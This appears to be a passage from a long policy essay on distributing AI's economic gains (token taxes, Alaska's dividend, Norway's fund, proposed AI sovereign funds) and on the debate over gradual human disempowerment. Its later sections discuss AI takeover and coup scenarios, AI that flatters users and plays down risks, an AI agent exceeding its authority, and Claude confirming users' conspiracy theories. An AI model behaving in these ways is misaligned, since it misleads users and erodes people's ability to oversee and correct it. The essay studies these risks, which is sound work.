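To avoid discouraging investment, the token tax would apply only to final customers, not to businesses that use AI to provide other goods or services. A student who pays for a chatbot would pay the tax, while an insurer that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI would not. Automation like the insurer's is what threatens wages and income tax revenue, so a token tax limited to consumers would miss most of the problem. Taxing businesses as well would bring in more revenue, but it would also raise the price of everything they made with AI.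 People who run models on their own computers could avoid the tax, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

They also draw on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who distinguish two stages. While people remain the main consumers, taxes on consumption can replace taxes on wages. If AI systems later consume most resources, governments will have to decide how much AI capital to take. A token tax is meant for the first stage.

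### What existing payments can show

Alaska has the longest-running dividend of this kind. Since 1982 the state has paid every eligible resident, including children, an equal sum each year from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

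Alaskans have had limited control over their dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the funding for it. The next year, Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the legislature's yearly decision, whatever the formula in state law. In 2018, voters elected a governor who promised much larger payments, but the legislature did not restore the old formula. People would have been in serious trouble if such a payment had been their only income.

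Norway saves its oil money in a fund and pays citizens no dividend from it. Under a rule its politicians have agreed on, the government aims to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year, and it spends this through the ordinary budget. According to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, the fund now holds $2.2 trillion and contributes more to the budget than current oil earnings do. It invests only abroad and votes at the annual meetings of the companies it owns. Norwegians therefore receive public services and an indirect say, but they don't own individual shares that they could sell or vote.

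The nonprofit OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of cash payments, which Saunders recalls in *AIPolitics 20* that Altman helped fund. From 2020 to 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. In a 2024 working paper, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. They had more leisure but did not find better jobs.

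These results show that most people keep working when a modest payment is added to their wages. This counters the fear that cash makes people idle, but that fear would hardly matter under full automation.

The trial cannot show how people would live with no prospect of a job, or what would happen to rents and other prices if everyone received the money. Its budget and end date were also fixed, so it did not test whether taxpayers would keep paying. Alaska and Norway do test this, but their governments still depend on people who work.

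### Whether people should be able to sell their share

*AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, has led to a dispute over whether people should be able to sell assets that a government gives them. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote it, offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) likewise calls it "a wish list". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay vastly superhuman AI from 2030 to 2040. The world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite strict limits on AI progress and robot production.

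Companies pay the American government for permits to use computing power and robots, and most of the fees go to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. According to Webull, the dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. At $45,000 each, the payments would cost about $12 trillion a year. Permits could work better than an ordinary capital tax because companies would have few places to move to while the two governments enforced the same limits. If their agreement collapsed, the dividend might collapse too.

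The epilogue is set further in the future, when people hold permanent claims on resources in space. People can trade these claims for assets on Earth, so those who were richest before advanced AI end up with far more of the claims. Everyone is rich by today's standards, but the inequality of ownership is permanent. This is presented as an acceptable drawback of an otherwise very good outcome.

Critics reply that a law could give everyone an equal claim and forbid them to sell it, borrow against it or lease it long-term. The United States already forbids people to sell their organs or sign away future Social Security payments. Russia allowed sales in the 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few businessmen controlled much of the economy.

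The Russian example is a good argument for limits on selling, especially soon after the handout, when people are poor and do not know what their shares are worth. But a permanent ban would stop people from making mutually beneficial trades or selling shares in a failing company. It also would not stop rich investors' other wealth from growing faster than these shares, so the shares could stay equally divided but become a tiny part of the economy.

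Another proposal is to hand out resources in stages, so that people born later also receive some and governments can correct early mistakes. A supplement to the scenario considers a similar scheme that distributes 10% immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Unless the rules prevented it, people would have a reason to create as many descendants or copies of themselves as possible before each round.

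*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the whole discussion, arguing that it takes "a huge lack of imagination" to expect today's property rights to survive advanced AI. If that is right, rules on selling will not help, because they work only if some institution can still enforce them.

### What governments and companies have done so far

Some schemes are already law, although none is nearly large enough to replace wages. Besides Alaska's dividend, the United States has Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 for each American child born between 2025 and 2028 into funds that track American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. If the money grew 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 by then. The child gains some ownership, but the fund's managers cast the shareholder votes.

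*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) notes that the federal government under President Trump has also taken direct stakes in several companies, including the chipmaker Intel. These deals pay nothing to individual citizens. The White House's AI Action Plan relies mainly on deregulation to create growth and jobs. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* warns that this approach could speed up the concentration of wealth.

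Larger public funds were still proposals in early October 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would give a national fund a 50% stake in the biggest AI companies, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion. In July, Altman proposed that leading AI companies contribute 5% of their shares, according to Internazionale's *L’impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026). Hill and Menke value that stake at about $800 billion.

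Selling a tenth of the fund's shares each year would raise an estimated $1.4 trillion over ten years if the shares rose by 10% annually. That is about $520 a year for each American adult, and the fund would gradually shrink. Sanders's fund could pay each adult about $780 a year indefinitely if it followed Norway's 3% spending rule. Norway's fund holds nearly $400,000 per citizen, while Sanders's would hold about $20,000. At today's valuations, neither American fund could support people without jobs, though either could pay substantial sums if AI companies became 100 times as valuable.

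*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making AI companies give half of their shares to a public fund. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) says that critics of government stakes overlook their political benefits, or "civic dividends". But *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. This suspicion is reasonable, because a government that pays its citizens out of AI profits loses money whenever it restrains the companies.

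As well as a fund, OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes shifting taxes from wages towards corporate income and capital gains, and suggests a levy on automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). The company warns that automation could otherwise destroy the revenue that pays for Social Security and food assistance. OpenAI calls the paper a starting point for debate (Cabili, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*), so it does not commit the company to anything.

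Before Anthropic's first public sale of shares, planned for November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a public fund based on 5% of the company's shares. Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every American child. TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* values Anthropic's fund at close to $50 billion, or roughly $150 per American, and a SpaceX share at about $150. It doubts that Musk will keep his promise and notes that Anthropic had not explained who would control its fund.

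An older idea, the Windfall Clause, would bind companies more firmly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies sign contracts to share their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. Companies risk little by signing early, when such profits seem unlikely. But few have shown interest, and the proposal "has mostly sat on the shelf", according to Valenti in *The Intelligence Dividend*.

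### What people in other countries could claim

Most people live in countries with no leading AI company. Their governments could not tax the owners of these companies or order the companies to hand over shares, but they could tax the companies' local sales, buy shares in them, or ask for part of what richer countries collect.

A token tax would let poorer countries collect revenue from AI that their own residents used. But a country where people spent $1 billion a year on AI services would raise only $100 million at a rate of 10%. The United States might also object. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A poorer country would have less power to resist than Canada did.

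Buying shares does not require American permission in the same way. Trammell told Patel that poorer countries should start buying soon, either through a national fund or by helping citizens to invest. Norway, a small country, owns part of thousands of foreign companies through its fund, but it had oil money to invest. A government that can barely pay its teachers would have to borrow or cut services to buy shares, and the shares might lose value.

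Imas thinks the right investment depends on whether AI turns out more like electricity or social media. Most of the value that electricity created went to the people and businesses that used it, and electricity companies kept little. Social media companies kept much more. If free models stay only six to nine months behind the best models, Nigerian businesses could use the free ones to become more productive, and an ordinary index fund would capture much of the gain. If a few private companies stay far ahead, poorer countries will struggle to buy a share of the profits.

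Trammell points out that fierce competition would leave companies less time to make their systems safe. He would accept a few companies leading the field if people everywhere owned shares in them.

Internazionale objects that American public funds would pay Americans with money from people in other countries. Norway's wealth came from its own seabed, but AI companies earn money all over the world and may put their data centres on other countries' land. If American sanctions hold back Chinese competitors, foreign customers pay higher prices, and an American fund would collect part of the difference. Some countries have begun to resist. A $1 billion data centre project in Kenya has stalled, and Mexico's president has said her country must not become the world's data centre. Foreign customers benefit from the AI they buy, so not all of the profit comes at their expense, but they would have no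 claim on the fund.

Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend, partly because many poorer governments could not deliver support on this scale themselves. It cites a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would go to the global South outside China.

*AI 2040* includes a limited version of such a dividend. The American government pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, or $4.8 trillion a year. That total is more than twenty times what rich countries now give in aid, and it would transform the lives of the poorest people. But the average payment is less than 3% of what an American receives in the dividend's first year. *AI 2040* gives foreigners a smaller sum only because that seemed more plausible, according to a commenter on *Job less utopia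 macroeconomics in the age of AGI*. Unlike Americans, foreign recipients could not vote against a politician who cut their dividend.

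## Whether people could keep steering institutions run by AI

Every scheme for sharing AI's gains needs someone who can fix it when it goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose the ability to make such fixes so completely that even company owners and heads of government would no longer be in control. Tom Davidson, one of the three researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups, disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He argues that in every convincing version of this scenario, either AI systems also fail to do what people want or a few people also end up with all the power. If AI systems do what their owners want, he sees no good reason to expect the owners to lose control.

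### Why owners and rulers might stay in charge

Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages. But the machines' earnings would go to their owners, who would be people. Even if AI systems could earn wages, he thinks they would save very little. Companies could quickly run more copies of any useful system, and competition between the copies would push their pay down towards the cost of their computing power. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

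One commenter objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their prices towards their costs. In practice some companies keep an advantage for decades and reinvest their profits. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close.

He makes a similar argument about culture. AI might produce most songs and articles, but people would still have the money, so producers would have to give them what they wanted. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were doing well.

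Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that culture largely determines what people want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for small payments. Some of these accounts influence American politics and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people behind them. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. That is true, but the owners would then have control, and they might profit most from whatever kept the audience watching. Kulveit's example is a good reason to doubt that money protects people from influence.

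Davidson is most sceptical that everyone would lose control of the state. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. He asks why these people would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing control of well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

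This is little comfort to most people, because Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how everyone outside a small group of owners and officials could lose influence. He mainly disagrees with Kulveit about whether that group would keep its power.

He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and he compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Well-aligned AI might give people more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves. But a child cannot dismiss her parents, however well they look after her, and people who hand decisions to AI stay in control only if they can take those decisions back.

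### Whose instructions a government's AI would follow

Kulveit thinks Davidson overestimates how much control the heads of large institutions have. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. Kings then had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. Today the authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what the taxes are or how the government spends the money.

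Kulveit expects AI systems in large organisations to serve the organisation's interests rather than those of the person at the top. If the American government's AI served the state, officials might end up approving decisions they had no real power to change. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state would fight this.

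Davidson asked why the people at the top would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI serving the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

Suppose a health ministry's AI has instructions to follow the law and keep waiting times short. A new minister wants local voters to decide which hospitals to close. The AI correctly calculates that this would make patients wait 6% longer. The minister could still go ahead, but she drops the idea because she would have to defend the longer waits in parliament. Her four successors do the same. After twenty years, the AI has followed its instructions and the ministers have kept their legal powers, but voters have had no say in which hospitals close.

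Davidson could reply that any of these ministers could have told the AI to give more weight to local choice. That is a good answer if ministers know which instruction to change and have the authority to change it. But the safeguards against coups deliberately limit that authority. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to obey the law even when a head of state orders otherwise, so a president must not be able to rewrite the systems' goals at will. The safest arrangement is probably to let a legislature change the goals in public while preventing any single leader from changing them in secret.

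Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit believes people could lose control even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He agrees that the danger would disappear if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, but that is a far more demanding standard. Davidson replied that he would be much less worried even under the weaker standard.

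### Why leaders might see the danger and carry on

Davidson expects rulers and chief executives to act once they realise they are about to lose power. Only a few of them would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking a promise.

Another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that leaders might understand the danger and still put the near future first. A ruler might accept being "rich and powerful for the next hundred years" and let his AI act freely afterwards. Once some leaders did this, the others would have to keep up or have nothing left to protect. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

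Davidson thought this story still depended on misaligned AI, because a ruler whose AI represented his interests could hand everything over to it without losing anything. The co-author disagreed, because he expected safe systems to perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competition would stop people from using the safe ones, even if developers knew how to build them.

Whether leaders could afford to stay in control therefore depends on whether they would pay for it once or continually. Suppose two companies of equal size would both grow 30% a year. One of them takes extra care, which either delays it by a single year or permanently reduces its growth to 27%:

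| Time passed | Careful company's share after a one-year delay | Careful company's share with slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 43% | 39% |
| 50 years | 43% | 24% |
| 100 years | 43% | 9% |

Davidson is probably right if engineers can solve the problem once, because owners then lose little by being careful. But if people have to check every new generation of AI, careful owners slowly become irrelevant. Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to stay expensive unless better tools and training bring the cost down, which supports the co-author's view. A government could protect careful companies by requiring the same care from their domestic competitors, but covering foreign competitors would take an international agreement.

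Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs. In his scenario, most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies gradually stop offering AI that is truthful about some subjects. Countries cannot make a deal because each would need to inspect the others' training data and code to trust their AI, and none will share theirs.

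He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI would have to be truthful wherever users could check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want truthful systems for their own use. A commenter pointed out that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson granted that AI advisers might not give enough warning of a future that was much worse than it could have been, though he thought they were more likely to warn of one in which everyone died.

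Finally, Davidson argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. People would understand it better once it had begun, and could have millions of AI systems work on it. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later. Waiting would be sensible if people kept the skills and legal powers to act, but riskier if, as Catalini and colleagues fear, automating junior jobs leaves too few human experts to notice what is wrong.

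### What happened to kings

David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also uses monarchs as a warning. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that kings once had absolute power but became figureheads. People who legally owned a vast machine economy they did not understand might end up in the same position. He does not claim to have a "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose their income, and thinks they might keep a small share of it forever.

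A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II also defied Parliament, and in 1688 his opponents drove him out and replaced him with a king who accepted much weaker powers. The French revolutionaries then executed Louis XVI, which gave British monarchs a strong reason to give way peacefully. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries while other countries surrendered, as in older AI takeover stories.

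The commenter is right about the turning points, but the monarchy also lost some of its power quietly. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. Parliament never abolished the royal veto, but a king who used it today would cause a constitutional crisis. Once violence had made clear which side would win a confrontation, the veto lapsed through disuse. The same could happen to a minister's power to overrule an AI system. If nobody used it for thirty years, officials might no longer know how to carry out an order to overrule the system, and voters might consider such an order reckless.

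A proposal by Sahoo might prevent this. It would always require human deliberation for some important government decisions, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it. It would also give organisations that work on long-term risks constitutionally protected budgets, so that the latest crisis could not use up their money. Sahoo accepts that this would be slow and wasteful. His simulation is weak evidence for the idea, but the case of the royal veto gives it some independent support.

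A more serious weakness of the analogy is that kings lost their power to other people, first to nobles and ministers and later to voters. The analogy shows that someone can keep a title after losing its power, but not that humans as a whole can lose power. So it fits Davidson's view, in which a few people take control, at least as well as it fits Kulveit's.

Another commenter noted that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. The great landowners put up with a king largely because he settled disputes between them without much bloodshed, and they lost this reason when kings began to gain real power. People might likewise keep a limited role in settling disputes between AI-run institutions, but only while that role was useful to the institutions.

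Kings also gave up power partly because writers persuaded them to. Most of the best writers were commoners, and even the French court read Voltaire because he was much wittier than the writers who flattered the aristocracy. AI could have a similar influence if it produced the most engaging books and films and used them to argue for giving AI more power. One commenter doubts this, because even a small budget might be enough to make content about as engaging as it can be. If supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing culture, their work might still be as entertaining as everyone else's, and people could choose the message they preferred. This is plausible for entertainment, but less reassuring if a larger budget also buys better ways to target and manipulate each person.

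### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues more broadly that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Jedlička says both describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although history suggests that people would organise and fight back.

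Jedlička argues that people act on what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. People who expected AI to take their jobs might strike, protest or change their vote years before any machine could replace them. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break like this, caused by the expectation of advanced AI rather than by the AI itself.

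If fear of AI made people organise early, while they still had bargaining power, they could use that power to win laws or ownership rights that might outlast their jobs.

Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments, markets and the media could correct one another, and give reasons to doubt it. Jedlička's own history of weapons also shows that society's response can speed up a technology. After American scientists built the atomic bomb, the government spent far more on military research. But he is right that the scenarios barely cover who would oppose the changes or what would happen when they did.

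Kulveit's co-author accused Davidson of the opposite mistake, looking at the economy on its own. The co-author worried most that the idea of handing power to AI as quickly as possible would become popular, and that culture, business and politics would then push one another in that direction. Davidson asked why the three would not keep one another healthy instead, given that they serve people fairly well now.

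This feedback strengthens whatever trend is already under way, so we can't tell from it whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Full automation would weaken people's influence over all three institutions at about the same time, which supports the pessimistic view. The outcome would then depend on how much people could correct in the early years.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions now serve people well enough for this kind of correction to work. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues' framework assumes they do, and that much of what follows from this assumption would need re-examining if it is wrong. This is a particular problem in countries without free elections, where people may have few ways to correct anything even before AI takes over their work.

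Two government failures show how people have corrected automated decisions so far, although both involved software much simpler than modern AI. In August 2020, with school exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had recommended. Students protested in the streets, and the government dropped the algorithm's grades four days after publishing them.

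Australia's "Robodebt" scheme took much longer to stop. From 2016 the government used an automated calculation to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits, many of whom owed nothing. Complaints and press reports began within months, but the government defended the scheme until late 2019, when it conceded in court that one of the debts was unlawful. It later repaid the money.

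The students all received their results on the same day, and parents, teachers and newspapers supported them, whereas the Australians received their letters one by one, and many were poor. People can therefore overturn automated decisions, but doing so is much harder when the victims are scattered and have little influence. Under full automation, more people might be in that position, and an AI system might also defend its decisions far better than those officials did.

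Duvenaud doubts that opposition would succeed. He expects politicians to promise that AI will never take people's jobs, then find no workable way to slow automation because of competition with other countries. He expects this to frustrate voters at every election. He also thinks governments tolerate protest today partly because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do and could use AI systems to organise, he believes governments would have to restrict protest or collapse.

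Duvenaud usefully corrects Jedlička by showing how resistance could lead to less freedom, but is too quick to conclude that large protests would lead to repression. A government facing millions of angry voters could also give them what they want, particularly if that cost only a small part of a much larger economy. Repression becomes more likely if voters can no longer remove the government, or if machines have replaced the police officers who might refuse to attack a crowd.

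Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70% to 80%. That is far more pessimistic than Davidson's guess, but the two estimates measure different things. Duvenaud's figure includes misaligned AI, and he thinks that in the most likely future, people are already losing influence when AI alignment fails or a faster takeover occurs.

### What recent evidence shows

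The best evidence about how people use AI is Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude. Severe risks were rare, but AI companies have so many users that rare problems can still affect a lot of people. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users a week. If each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 carried a severe risk of giving the user false beliefs, that would be 400,000 conversations a week. In the study, about one conversation in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable, and the risks were generally greater in those conversations.

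Some users called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers found signs of actual harm in a few cases. Some people had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others had sent messages Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Those users had lost some control over their own lives, at least for a while. Those who regretted it had noticed the loss, which is the first step towards correcting it. We can learn little from their experience about whether people can steer a ministry or a company. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating every kind of reliance as a loss. Someone who uses satellite navigation may forget how to find her way by the stars but still get where she wants to go.

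Companies may not be able to fix the problem just by asking users what they like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to answers that carried a greater risk of disempowering the user.

Members of Britain's House of Commons also appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for such systems, though he thinks voters may feel better represented at first. An AI-drafted speech is not evidence of lost control, because politicians have long used human speechwriters and can still edit the draft. We would learn more from how often politicians reject the AI's advice and whether officials then carry out the politicians' decisions.

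Other developments need similar care:

| Development | What it can show | What we would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of a company's research | Delegation, which is neither loss of control nor correction | Whether managers can judge the results and stop the work |
| An AI agent goes beyond its authority | Loss of control over that system | Whether people noticed, stopped it and prevented a repeat |
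| A company pauses its own work | Correction by its managers | Whether anyone outside the company could have made it pause |
| Companies sign a letter or voluntary agreement | Neither, until someone gives up something valuable | Whether anyone can enforce it |
| A legislature passes a law | Correction by elected politicians | Whether officials can detect and punish violations |
| A survey finds support for more human control | Neither, because it measures only what people want | Whether politicians act on it |

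American politics offers some evidence that elected politicians can still overrule the AI industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both decisions went against what much of the industry wanted. But publishing a plan is a modest demand, and neither decision required anyone to slow down or to keep people in charge of a particular task.

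Most respondents in the survey on public ownership of AI companies backed a proposal much more radical than any law passed so far. This does not show that voters have lost control, because popular ideas often take years to become law and many never do.

Duvenaud's prediction provides a clearer test. If voters in several democracies repeatedly elected governments that promised to keep people in charge of important decisions, and those governments repeatedly failed, that would be strong evidence that elections no longer controlled how countries use AI. If even one large democracy kept such a promise for a decade without falling far behind its rivals, his claim that competition leaves governments no choice would look much weaker.
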